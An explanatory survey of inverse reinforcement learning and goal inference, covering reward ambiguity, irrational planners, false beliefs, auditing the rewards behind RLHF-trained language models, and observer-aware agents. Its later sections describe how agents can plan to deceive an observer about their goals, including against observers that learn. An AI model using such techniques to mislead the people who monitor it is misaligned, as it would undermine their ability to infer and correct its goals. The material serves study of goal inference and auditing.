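Potential shaping produces such rewards. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero wherever the task ends, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

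Over a whole journey, the additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. The differences in value between its options therefore stay the same.

In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to A. A step left raises the potential by 1, so its reward rises from −1 to 0. The reward for staying put is still −1, and the reward for a step right is now −2. At every cell between the goals, the Q-values for these three actions are also 0, −1 and −2. The gaps between the Q-values are the same as before, so the softmax probabilities are too. Yet the new rewards seem to describe someone who has no interest in A, dislikes standing still and dislikes stepping right even more.

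*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which rewards an observer with unlimited data can't tell apart. If the agent follows a softmax policy, two rewards predict the same behaviour only when potential shaping and an operation called S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. The maximum-entropy policy has the same ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the shaping result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on discrete choice.

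S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the corridor is slippery, so an attempted step left succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent right. If we add 3 to the reward when the attempt succeeds and subtract 27 when the agent slips, the average change is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 27 = 0, so the agent behaves as it did before.

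An optimal agent reveals less than a softmax agent. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal agent's policy identifies only which actions are best in each state, not how much worse the others are. In the variant of the corridor where the agent may finish at either goal and receives a prize there, an optimal agent at cell 0 always goes left, whether A's prize is larger than B's by 0.5 or by 1. A softmax agent with β = 1 goes left 1.6 times as often as right when the difference is 0.5, and 2.7 times as often when it is 1. An observer who knows β can therefore work out the difference between the prizes from how often the agent mistakenly goes right.

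An optimal agent also visits fewer places than a softmax agent, which eventually goes everywhere it can reach. If the optimal agent always walks from cell 0 to A, the observer never sees what it would do at cell 2.

Skalse and colleagues find that most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, because the rewards it can't tell apart have the same optimal policies there. Those rewards may have different optimal policies in another environment. Suppose a robot learned the reward with the +3 and −27 adjustments on the slippery floor, and someone dries the floor. Every step left now succeeds and has a reward of −1 + 3 = 2, while a step right still has a reward of −1. The robot gains 1 each time it steps left and back again, so its best plan is to pace forever without reaching A.

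Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ, behaviour in the first does not constrain the average reward in the second. The proof requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. The ambiguity is smaller for simpler rewards.

### Goals and planners

So far, the observer has known how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They call the process a planner, meaning a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy p(R). The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and confusions. Their argument runs as follows:

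1. Suppose the observer already knows the agent's entire policy. More observation then can't help, because the observer can predict every action.
2. The policy constrains only the pair of planner and reward. For any reward at all, some planner produces the observed policy, if only one that ignores the reward and always returns that policy.
3. The observer therefore needs a prior over pairs. An obvious choice is to favour simple pairs, where the complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.
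4. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest. A program for any pair that fits is nearly a program for the policy, since it only has to run the planner on the reward. Given the policy, a few more instructions are enough to build an absurd pair, such as a planner that looks only at the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does.
5. Every pair has an opposite of about the same complexity. Reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner reverse it back before planning. The policy is the same, but the agent now wants the opposite of what it pursues.
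6. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify a great many facts about human biases.

It follows that simplicity doesn't select the right pair and may favour a wrong one.

The corridor contains examples of both kinds of wrong pair. A planner that looks only one action ahead has the same softmax probabilities if it is paired with the reward of 0 for left, −1 for stay and −2 for right. So does a reversed agent that wants B and has β = −1, which makes it favour worse actions. At cell 0 its Q-values are −5 for left, −4 for stay and −3 for right. The exponentials of −Q are 148.4, 54.6 and 20.1, which give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. An agent that wants A with β = 1 has exactly the same probabilities at every cell between the goals.

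Suppose the observer gives each goal a prior of 0.5 and gives β = −1 a prior of 0.01 under either goal. One step left raises the probability of A to 0.873. If the agent kept moving left down a much longer corridor, that probability would approach 0.99 but never exceed it. The remaining 0.01 is the probability that the agent is reversed and wants B, and it is set entirely by the prior.

Armstrong and Mindermann present the sixth step as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. One concerns anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full description of a person's planner would have to specify why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that the policy alone doesn't determine which explanation is reasonable.

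The fifth step doesn't depend on the conjecture, but two pairs with "about the same complexity" can still differ greatly in probability. If the prior probability halves with every extra bit and the reversal takes ten bits, the simpler pair starts out about 1,000 times as probable. But the proof doesn't establish which pair is simpler, and the answer can change with the programming language. The argument is therefore strong against the view that simplicity alone can identify the right pair, but weaker as support for the claim that the two pairs are equally believable.

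### Ways to separate the pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. In the corridor, assuming that β is positive is enough to choose between the two agents. Fitting β to records of agents with known goals also relies on an outside assumption. Farhadi and colleagues, who did this with cursor movements, assumed that the participants wanted to reach the targets they were given.

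Another option is to watch the agent in more environments, which separates hypotheses that agree only by coincidence. For example, if B moves to −5, so that both goals are on the left, the agent that wants B with β = −1 turns right. More environments can't separate the opposites in the fifth step, because the planner reverses the sign of whatever reward it receives. The pair therefore produces the same behaviour as the original in every possible environment.

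The observer can also ask the agent to compare short pieces of behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons can remove the ambiguity from shaping. Suppose the observer asks whether a single step left is better than a single step right. Under the original reward, both steps earn −1, so the agent chooses each answer half the time. Under the shaped reward, they earn 0 and −2, so a softmax agent with β = 1 prefers the step left 88% of the time. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, only the rewards for impossible moves remain unknown. The result relies on softmax noise in the answers, because answers without noise would reveal only the order of the options.

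*CRED* (2026) applies this to learning from preferences. It chooses both the environment and the two paths that a person compares, because the same question can be more informative in one environment than in another.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to an agent's answers about its goals. An agent whose planner minimizes its reward could choose its answers with the same planner, so they would match its actions. Asking helps only if the observer assumes that people describe what they want more reliably than they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

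### Agents with false beliefs

Mistaken beliefs create the same ambiguity. If an agent wants B but wrongly thinks the two goals have swapped places, it steps left with probability 0.665, just like a well-informed agent that wants A. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that if a model leaves out part of the agent's situation, the inferred reward can include the effects of the agent's beliefs and constraints. For example, a commuter who never takes the train may dislike trains or may not know that the station has reopened.

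The remedy is to infer goals and beliefs together. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, use the following form, which they describe as similar to a 2017 model by Baker and colleagues:

Actions alone may not reveal an agent's goal, because the policy π depends on both the goal g and the agent's beliefs b. An observer who sees only the actions a must infer the goal and beliefs together, summing over the possible states s: P(g, b₀…b_T | a₁…a_T) ∝ Σ P(s₀) × P(b₀ | s₀) × P(g) × Π [T(s_{t−1}, a_t, s_t) × P(b_t | s_t) × π(a_t | b_{t−1}, g)]. If two combinations of goal and beliefs give the observed actions the same probability under π, their relative probability depends only on the prior P(g) and on how likely each sequence of beliefs is given the possible states.

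The sum runs over the possible sequences of states and the product over the time steps t. The agent chooses each action based on its goal g and its latest belief b, while the world changes according to its true state s. The factor P(b_t | s_t) is the probability that the agent holds belief b_t when the true state is s_t, so the observer has to know something about the agent's perception.

Suppose the observer gives a 0.1 probability to the agent believing that each goal is where the other one is. After three steps left, the agent is at −3, and the probability that it wants A is 0.90. Almost all of the other 0.10 is the probability that it wants B and has gone to the wrong place. Suppose also that the agent can see which goal it has reached, and that an agent in the cell it wants stays there with probability 0.787 and otherwise steps left or right with equal probability. If the agent then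 steps right, the probability that it wants A falls to 0.59, and a second step right reduces it to 0.16. But if the corridor is too dark for the agent to see where it is, a mistaken agent that wants B will behave at −3 just as an agent that wants A would, so the observer will never learn which goal it wants.

Ying and colleagues tested joint inference with 100 people and 18 versions of the gem maze, in which closed boxes might hold keys. Only the player knew what was in the boxes. If the player needed a blue key and walked past box 1, for instance, participants concluded that the player believed box 1 had no blue key. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.93 for goals and up to 0.92 for statements about beliefs. These figures measure only how well the model agrees with people. The experiment also didn't test whether the model can detect a false belief, because the players'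 beliefs were always true.

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) allows for false beliefs by treating the agent as rational under possibly wrong assumptions. A simulated animal forages at two boxes where food comes and goes, and coloured lights give unreliable hints about which box is full. In one test, food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 per step, but the animal acted as if the probability were 0.2. The method alternates between estimating what the animal believed at each moment and adjusting the assumed rates, rewards and penalties to make the animal's actions more probable. Wu and colleagues report that it recovered both the false assumptions and the rewards. The test was favourable because the simulated animal fitted the model, and the observer knew the structure of the task and saw every hint that the animal saw.

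Most of the difficulty in working out what an agent believes is often in knowing what it could see. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a system on the language model GPT-4o and tested it on stories in which someone moves an object while another character isn't watching. When the system kept a separate record of what each character had perceived, its accuracy on questions about the characters' beliefs rose from 22% to 99%. With or without these records, it was always right about where the object really was.

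### The cost of a wrong model of rationality

The effect of a wrong model of the agent depends on the kind of mistake. In the corridor with equal priors, assuming the wrong positive β changes the observer's confidence but never which goal it finds more probable, because every step left favours A at any positive β. Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 wants A and steps right by mistake, which happens 19% of the time. An observer with the correct β then gives B a probability of 0.731, while one who assumes β = 5 gives it 0.99995. Both need to see two net steps left before they favour A. Getting the sign of β wrong reverses the conclusion, and more data makes the observer surer of the wrong goal.

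Systematic errors can also make the observer confidently wrong. Suppose A is at −3 with a prize of 5, B is at +5 with a prize of 20, and each step subtracts 1. The agent plans only three steps ahead, so it never considers B and always walks to A. An observer who assumes full planning infers that 5 − 3 is at least B's prize minus 5, so B's prize is at most 7. If the observer then helps by carrying the agent to A, each trip yields 2 instead of the 15 available at B. Watching more trips only strengthens the false conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same objection to softmax models in general, since repeated mistakes of one kind mislead an observer who expects random ones.

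An observer that knows the agent looks three steps ahead avoids the error, because it realizes that the walk to A is no evidence about B's prize. It can move B to +3, so that both goals are within three steps of cell 0, and see which one the agent chooses. The agent's mistakes can even help an observer that models them correctly, as they did when the softmax agent's wrong turns revealed the difference between the prizes.

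In Ying and colleagues' experiment, a comparison model with a poor account of planning matched people's goal judgments much less closely than the full model did, with a correlation of 0.17 against 0.93. It assumed that players always move physically closer to their goal, so it couldn't explain a detour to fetch a key. This was an extreme simplification, and smaller errors may do less harm. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend their guarantees to cases where the observer assumes the wrong β. The additional error is proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal, so a wrong β adds the least error when the agent is nearly optimal.

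### Choosing where to watch

An observer who can change the surroundings doesn't have to wait for an informative action. The next table gives the probability that five different agents press "left" at cell 0 in four versions of the corridor. All five agents behave identically in the original. In the third version, the "left" button moves the agent right and the "right" button moves it left, and every agent knows this. In the fourth, walls block both goals and the agent has ten turns. β is 1 except where the table gives β = −1.

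| Agent | Original | B moved to −5 | Buttons reversed | Goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.333 |
| Wants B, with β = −1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.333 |
| Dislikes every action except pressing "left" | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Wants B, but has the two goals swapped in its mind | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.333 |
| Opposite of A's reward, with a planner that reverses it | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.333 |

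Moving B identifies the agent with β = −1, and either of the last two changes identifies the one that just likes pressing "left". None of the changes identifies the agent with the swapped goals, because for that the agent has to see where it has arrived. The last agent always acts the same way as the first.

Whether an inferred reward transfers to new environments can depend on which environments the observer has seen. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that the reward will transfer if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, even when the observer can't identify the reward completely. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the choice of environment can matter even with unlimited feedback. In its example, two grids have the same kinds of cell in different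 layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but one learned in the second can fail in the first.

Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing among environments when demonstrations are hard to collect. For each environment, it calculates how strongly the agent's best policy would respond to small changes in different parts of the reward. If a part doesn't affect the policy, the observer can't learn about it in that environment, however many demonstrations they collect. The method first uses every environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts that earlier demonstrations covered poorly.

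They prove that, after this warm-up, the loss from using the inferred reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. In an environment outside the set, some loss may be permanent if the best policy there depends on a part of the reward that no available environment reveals.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. Like the blocked corridor, these mazes were useful because an agent that wanders at random when it can't reach its goals has no preference among the other cells.

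The advantage of choosing environments actively depended on how the environments differed. Villin and colleagues also used random problems with 20 states, and measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. When the ten training environments were all about equally different from one another, choosing actively gave a loss of 0.029, cycling through them gave 0.032, and watching in just one gave 0.182. Most of the improvement over a single environment therefore came from variety, and careful selection added little. When some environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual, the losses were 0.126, 0.196 and 0.244, respectively. The tests used small problems in which the agent followed the assumed model exactly, with a known β.

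The best environment also depends on what the observer wants to learn. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, choose environments for inferring how far ahead people plan and how much they remember. Their measure is the expected information gain, which is the observer's present uncertainty minus its average uncertainty after watching:

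EIG(environment) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | actions)],

where θ is what the observer wants to know and H is entropy. They found no single environment that was best for every purpose.

The corridor has the same trade-off. Suppose the observer is unsure whether the agent wants A or B and whether β is 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. If both goals are on the left, one step gives the observer some information about the sign of β but none about the goal. In the original corridor, one step gives no information about either taken separately. But once the observer knows that β is 1, one step there gives an average of 0.36 bits about the goal, out of a possible 1. The observer should therefore use the corridor with both goals on the left to learn β, then the original corridor to learn the goal.

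*RevengeBench* (2026) tests a broader form of this skill. In it, twelve language-model coding agents perturb an unknown player in a game, watch how it responds, and try to write a program that behaves the same way. The player may follow routines or exceptions that no reward would describe neatly.

### Recovering the rewards of language models

Researchers can test goal inference unusually directly on language models, because they can train a model on a known reward and then try to infer that reward from its output. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

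In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. For each model, they then fitted a reward that scored the trained version's responses above the original's. The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with accuracies of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. These accuracies were slightly higher than that of the reward used in training, so the inferred rewards weren't exact copies of it. In a simpler demonstration with 500 short sentences, the inferred reward found 90% of the positive cases, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40.

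Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. Each reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, with weights θ. The probability of preferring the trained model's response o⁺ to the original model's response o⁻ is

P(o⁺ preferred | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)))),

which is a softmax over two options with α in place of β. The posterior from each batch of responses becomes the prior for the next, and its spread measures how much ambiguity is left. Bou and colleagues report that the spread shrank over successive batches, and that retraining the original model on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The retraining is the more persuasive evidence, since a posterior can also narrow around a wrong reward if the likelihood is wrong.

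The most detailed results come from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They start from the policy that RLHF should produce if it fully succeeds:

π_trained(response | prompt) = π_original(response | prompt) × exp(R(prompt, response)/β) / Z(prompt).

The reward is therefore related to how much more likely training made each response. To avoid computing Z, Beigi and colleagues mix one response from the trained model with four from the original, and fit a reward that distinguishes the trained model's response from the others. They tested this on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and both rewards scored the same response higher in 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs.

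They also trained new models on the inferred rewards and had GPT-4 compare the responses with those of the original trained models. The new models won 45.8% to 49.2% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean that GPT-4 had no preference. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on the paired responses without inferring a separate reward, did slightly better in a comparison of methods, at 49.6% against 48.1%. However, researchers can inspect an explicit reward. Beigi and colleagues split theirs into features, but they needed labelled examples of bad behaviour to find the ones that rewarded padding and needless refusals.

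The formula also shows that responses can't reveal whether the reward favours one prompt over another. Adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes Z by a matching factor and leaves the policy unchanged. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same policy, and aim only to find one that explains how training changed the model.

These experiments avoid most of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the researchers knew the planner. They had chosen the training method and had the model from before training for comparison. The models were also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. An auditor who has only the finished model would have to make assumptions about how well training worked, and any error in those assumptions would cause errors in the inferred reward.

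## Agents that know they are watched

Every update so far has treated the agent's actions only as means to its goal. This is the keyhole assumption, under which the agent either does not know or does not care that someone is watching. Miura and Zilberstein note that most methods for inferring goals from behaviour rely on it, including Baker and colleagues' softmax update and Ramírez and Geffner's cost-based method.

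An agent that knows about the observer can exploit the way the observer updates its beliefs about the agent's goal. In Miura and Zilberstein's example, an agent with two possible goals, X and Y, goes to Y to mislead the observer. If the observer expects this deception, it may infer from the same behaviour that the goal is X.

In the corridor, an agent that wants A could try to mislead an observer by first stepping right, toward B, which adds only two steps to its journey. At β = 1 and with equal priors, an observer who makes the keyhole assumption would then give B a probability of 0.881. An observer who expected the trick would count the step as evidence for A.

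Agents can also use the update to help the observer. A driverless car that has noticed a pedestrian may brake earlier than it needs to, so that the pedestrian can see that it will stop.

### Rewards that depend on the observer's belief

Miura and Zilberstein's observer-aware MDP describes both kinds of agent. It keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP and adds three things:

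- Θ is a set of types, such as possible goals or abilities.
- B is a rule that gives the observer's belief about the type after any history of states and actions.
- R(s, a, b) is the agent's reward, which can depend on the observer's belief b as well as on the state and action.

The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)], where bₜ = B(history up to time t).

B is the agent's model of the observer, and the real observer may not reason the way B predicts. Miura and Zilberstein usually set B to the softmax update, so their agent plans as if the observer makes the keyhole assumption.

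Different rewards produce different kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Aim | Reward for the belief b |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Make the true goal clear | −(distance from b to certainty about the true goal) |
| Explicable | Look purposeful | −b(random agent) |
| Predictable | Make the next action easy to guess | −P(the observer's best guess is wrong) |
| Deceptive, by simulation | Make the observer believe in a false goal g′ | b(g′) |
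| Deceptive, by dissimulation | Keep the observer unsure | Entropy of b |

Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) later introduced the reward for predictability in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*. Miura and Zilberstein had considered rewarding the agent for making its entire remaining path easy to guess, but that would require a separate type for every possible path.

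In their maze, a first step south is a poor move for either goal, but at β = 1 it is more probable under A (0.08) than under B (0.05). A legible agent that wants A therefore detours south to signal its goal. If the agent must also be explicable, it takes a smaller detour, because moving away from both goals makes it look more like a random agent.

The same thing happens when an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "arms" and the observer thinks it might be spelling "rams". The best plans for both words can begin by removing the S. The most legible plan instead begins by putting R on A, which makes "rams" take more moves to spell.

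An agent can also demonstrate an ability. If the observer doubts that the agent can handle an oddly shaped block, the agent can pick the block up and put it down again before starting work. If it gets no reward for looking purposeful, it might keep doing this indefinitely.

Deceptive agents have a similar problem, because an agent can hide its goal well by doing nothing. Suppose an agent in the corridor wants to reach A, and each turn until it arrives it receives the usual −1 plus a bonus of 2 × b(B). Standing at cell 2, where b(B) is 0.982, gives it 0.96 per turn, so its best plan is to wait there forever. If it has to reach A within five turns, its best plan is to take one step right and then four steps left, for a total of −1.96, compared with −2.72 for walking straight to A.

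*Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) describes an agent that can send messages as well as act. In one example there are five possible goals. The agent's first steps make two of them unlikely, the message "green" makes a third unlikely, and the message "square" leaves only one. The agent does best to delay the first message until its movements have ruled out a green goal that the messages would not have excluded. The observer assumes that the agent usually sends true messages and sometimes sends false ones by mistake. This applies the keyhole assumption to messages, and an agent that lies deliberately could exploit it.

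### How hard the planning is

An observer-aware agent has to consider past events as well as the current state when it chooses an action, because its reward also depends on the observer's belief, which depends on everything the observer has seen. Miura and Zilberstein prove that, with a Bayesian observer, deciding whether some policy reaches a given total reward within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and no known method solves them quickly in every case.

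The proof uses the observer's belief as a memory. Each choice can permanently reduce the probability of some type to zero, so the final belief records all the choices. A reward that depends on this record can encode a difficult logical puzzle. The problem is NP-hard even when each action has only one possible outcome and the policy must depend only on the current state.

These results are still better than those for interactive POMDPs, whose complexity researchers consider doubly exponential. Miura and Zilberstein show that an interactive POMDP reduces to an observer-aware MDP if the observer only watches, the agent knows how the observer reasons, the observer sees every state and action, the agent sees every state, and the reward has the form given above. The agent then always knows what the observer believes and doesn't need to keep a probability for each possible observer.

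Exact planning works for some small problems. An exact search limited to 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory failed on the legible maze and on one of the driving problems. It did better with the blocks, where it could skip much of the search. UCT, which estimates the value of actions by simulating random continuations, improved on ordinary goal-directed behaviour in every problem except one where that behaviour was already optimal. UCT doesn't guarantee an optimal policy after a fixed number of simulations. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) later divided the possible beliefs into a grid to obtain algorithms with performance guarantees. One of these did about as well as the earlier method when stopped early.

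### Do people fall for it?

In these planning problems, the observer is a mathematical model. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same approach can influence human observers. They modeled an animator as choosing a character's actions so that a Bayesian audience reaches the intended conclusion.

One set of animations showed a robot and a living cube of cheese in a kitchen, where the robot could help the cheese reach its goal or get in its way. When the robot followed the best policy for a helper, 6% of viewers on average said that it was helping. It often did nothing, because the cheese was managing without it. When Chandra and colleagues instead chose the actions that would best convince a simulated observer that it was helping, the figure rose to 73%. For hindering, the figure rose from 29% to 62%. The experiment had 98 participants.

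In another test, a hopping lamp pulled a box up a hill and pretended to struggle. Of 35 participants, 95.7% judged its box heavier than an identical box pulled by a lamp that wasn't pretending, and 68.6% even judged it heavier than a box five times its weight. Nobody had told the participants that the lamps could pretend, so the experiment shows that people can be fooled when they have no reason for suspicion. It doesn't show how they would judge a lamp they knew was pretending.

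### Observers who see only part of what happens

Lepers and colleagues extended observer-aware MDPs to observers with a limited view. The agent knows the full state and also what the observer has seen. The observer keeps a probability b(s) for each state s, which includes the agent's goal. After a new observation o, its probability for state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ Σ O(o | a, s′) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × π(a | s) × b(s).

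The first sum runs over the agent's possible actions a and the second over the earlier states s. O(o | a, s′) is the probability of the observation, and π is the softmax policy that the observer expects. Summing b′ over all states that share a goal gives that goal's probability.

Under this rule, not seeing the agent is also evidence. Suppose the observer of the corridor can see only cell 1, and after one turn the agent isn't there. At β = 1, the probability of this absence is 0.910 if the agent wants A and 0.335 if it wants B, so the posterior for A rises to 0.731.

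Lepers and colleagues also replaced the fixed type with a target variable that can change at every step. The target can be a goal that the agent may abandon. It can also be the agent's next action, which is how they model predictability.

One test of the method used a simulated maze in which the observer could see only a single row of cells, and the agent had to cross that row to reach one of three goals. A legible agent heading for the left-hand goal crossed at the far left, then went back to the same visible cell several times before continuing. It went back because the rest of the route was long and hidden, and any doubt the observer still had would have reduced the agent's reward at every remaining step. In a smaller simulated maze, the agent didn't return to the visible cell.

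In another maze, the observer had only a 50% chance of noticing the agent in each visible cell. The agent took a longer route that passed through more visible cells.

The size of the benefit varied. In the next table, scores closer to zero are better, and each includes a movement penalty where the researchers used one.

| Aim | Observer-aware agent | Shortest path | Softmax policy |
|---|---|---|---|
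| Legible, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 |
| Legible, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | −7.59 |
| Explicable | −1.05 | −1.51 | −3.09 |
| Predictable actions | −1.61 | −3.41 | −6.30 |
| Predictable positions | −2.46 | −8.40 | −10.99 |

For legibility, the improvement over taking a shortest path was only about 13%. These scores also assume that the observer reasons exactly as the agent expects. A person who saw the agent keep returning to the same cell might decide it was broken, but the simulated observer considered only agents heading for one of the three goals.

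With no penalty for delay, the predictable agent could keep trying to move down in a place where it couldn't move. The observer thought the agent was probably somewhere else and predicted "down" correctly every time. A small penalty for each move solved the problem.

### Legible plans from standard planners

These methods need special algorithms. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) instead uses existing software that accepts problems in PDDL, a standard planning language. The work dates back to at least August 2021, since a copy of the manuscript on a university website lists links last checked that month.

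Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the planner for up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal.
2. Translate each plan into the observer's version of the problem, which may leave out things that only the agent knows.
3. After each action in the plan, work out what the observer would believe, and measure how close that is to certainty about the true goal. Average the results over the whole plan.
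4. Choose the plan with the highest average after subtracting a penalty, γ × the plan's length. This γ is a weight, not a discount factor.

The observer's belief in a goal depends on the cost of the best plan for reaching it divided by the cost of the best such plan that includes the observed actions. After one step left in the corridor, this ratio is 3/3 = 1 for A and 3/5 = 0.6 for B. If both goals were 30 cells away, B's ratio would be 30/32, or 0.94, and the same step would be much weaker evidence, whereas a softmax observer would treat the two cases alike.

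The translation in step 2 matters when the agent knows more than the observer. In Persiani and Hellström's example, a rescue robot has found obstacles that aren't on its commander's map. The robot chooses a route that looks clear on that map, even though the route crosses some of the obstacles.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine kinds of planning problem, with ten problems of each kind and four possible goals per problem. The next table covers five of the nine kinds and compares the chosen plans with the shortest ones when the observer sees everything.

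| Problem | Legibility, γ = 0 | Length, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | × 3.08 | × 3.21 | × 1.43 | × 1.17 |
| Blocks | × 2.44 | × 6.24 | × 1.24 | × 2.54 |
| Ferry | × 1.58 | × 1.30 | × 1.16 | × 1.08 |
| Grid | × 1.03 | × 1.35 | × 1.00 | × 1.22 |
| Intrusion | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |

Without a penalty for length, some plans looped because repeating certain actions kept making the goal clearer to the simulated observer. At γ = 0.1, the chosen plans were almost the same as the shortest ones. No people took part, and Persiani and Hellström leave open whether their measure matches what people find legible.

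### Updating on an agent that models the observer

An observer who knows that the agent is planning around its beliefs should take this into account. Instead of an ordinary softmax policy, it should use the policy of an agent that expects the observer to follow belief rule B:

b′(g) ∝ b(g) × π(a | history, g, B).

But an observer that updates this way no longer follows B. If the agent realizes this, it will plan around the new rule, and the observer will have to change its rule again.

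Suppose the agent in the corridor wants to mislead the observer about its goal and can take a detour. Each row of the table assumes the agent knows how the observer in the row above interprets its first step.

| How the agent reasons | First step if it wants A | What an observer who expects this infers from a step left |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the observer | Left | A |
| It misleads the observer above | Right | B |
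| It misleads the observer above | Left | A |
| It misleads the observer above | Right | B |

The conclusion reverses at every level, so reasoning further doesn't bring the observer any closer to an answer.

If the agent is cooperative, the regress can end. In the grid example, one goal is directly above the agent, one is above and to the left, and one is above and to the right. After a first move up, the strict-optimality rule assigns a probability of 1/2 to the goal directly above. But a legible agent that wanted either of the other goals would have moved sideways first, because that identifies the goal at once. An observer who knows this can be certain, after a move up, that the goal is directly above. The agent has no reason to change its behaviour in response, so the regress stops.

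Published models of deception stop the regress in different places. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) uses an observer who expects the agent to take a near-optimal path. Lepers and colleagues say that their observer doesn't suspect deception, and they leave observers who do to game theory. Miura and Zilberstein's framework allows B to include deeper reasoning, but someone has to supply that rule. Interactive POMDPs go further by modeling nested beliefs to a chosen depth, but an opponent who reasons one level deeper can still exploit the observer.

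Another option is to look for an equilibrium between the deceiver and the observer. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) does this with a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It criticizes earlier work for assuming that the deceiver knows the observer's inference method and for ignoring what the observer does with its beliefs.

In a simple game set in the corridor, the two goals are equally likely, and the observer guesses the goal after the agent's first step. The agent gains v if the guess is wrong and loses 2 if it starts in the wrong direction. If v is less than 2, the agent always walks straight to its goal in equilibrium, so the keyhole assumption gives the right answer even though the agent knows it is being watched.

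If v is 4, the agent can't always walk straight to its goal in equilibrium, because the observer would then trust the first step and the agent would gain by starting in the wrong direction. In the symmetric equilibrium, the agent starts in the wrong direction half the time, so its first step reveals nothing about its goal. The observer guesses that the goal lies in the direction of the first step with probability 0.75, which makes the two first steps equally good for the agent. The guess is right half the time, as it would be if the observer hadn't watched.

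The observer can also learn from experience. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of criminals who watch the same cash vans day after day. In the paper's model, the observer sees the start of each journey and guesses the destination. It then finds out the full route and the true destination, and uses them to update a neural network. The agent finds out what the observer guessed.

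Deceptive routes planned for a fixed observer soon stopped working against one that learned. An agent that changed its policy after each journey did better, but it was always adapting to an outdated version of the observer. Cao and colleagues therefore also trained the agent's starting policy to cope with how the observer learns. They report that this agent kept deceiving the observer in grid-world tests without taking much longer routes. The regress here becomes a contest over time whose outcome depends on which side adapts faster. An observer that never discovers the true destinations would lack the data it needs to adapt.

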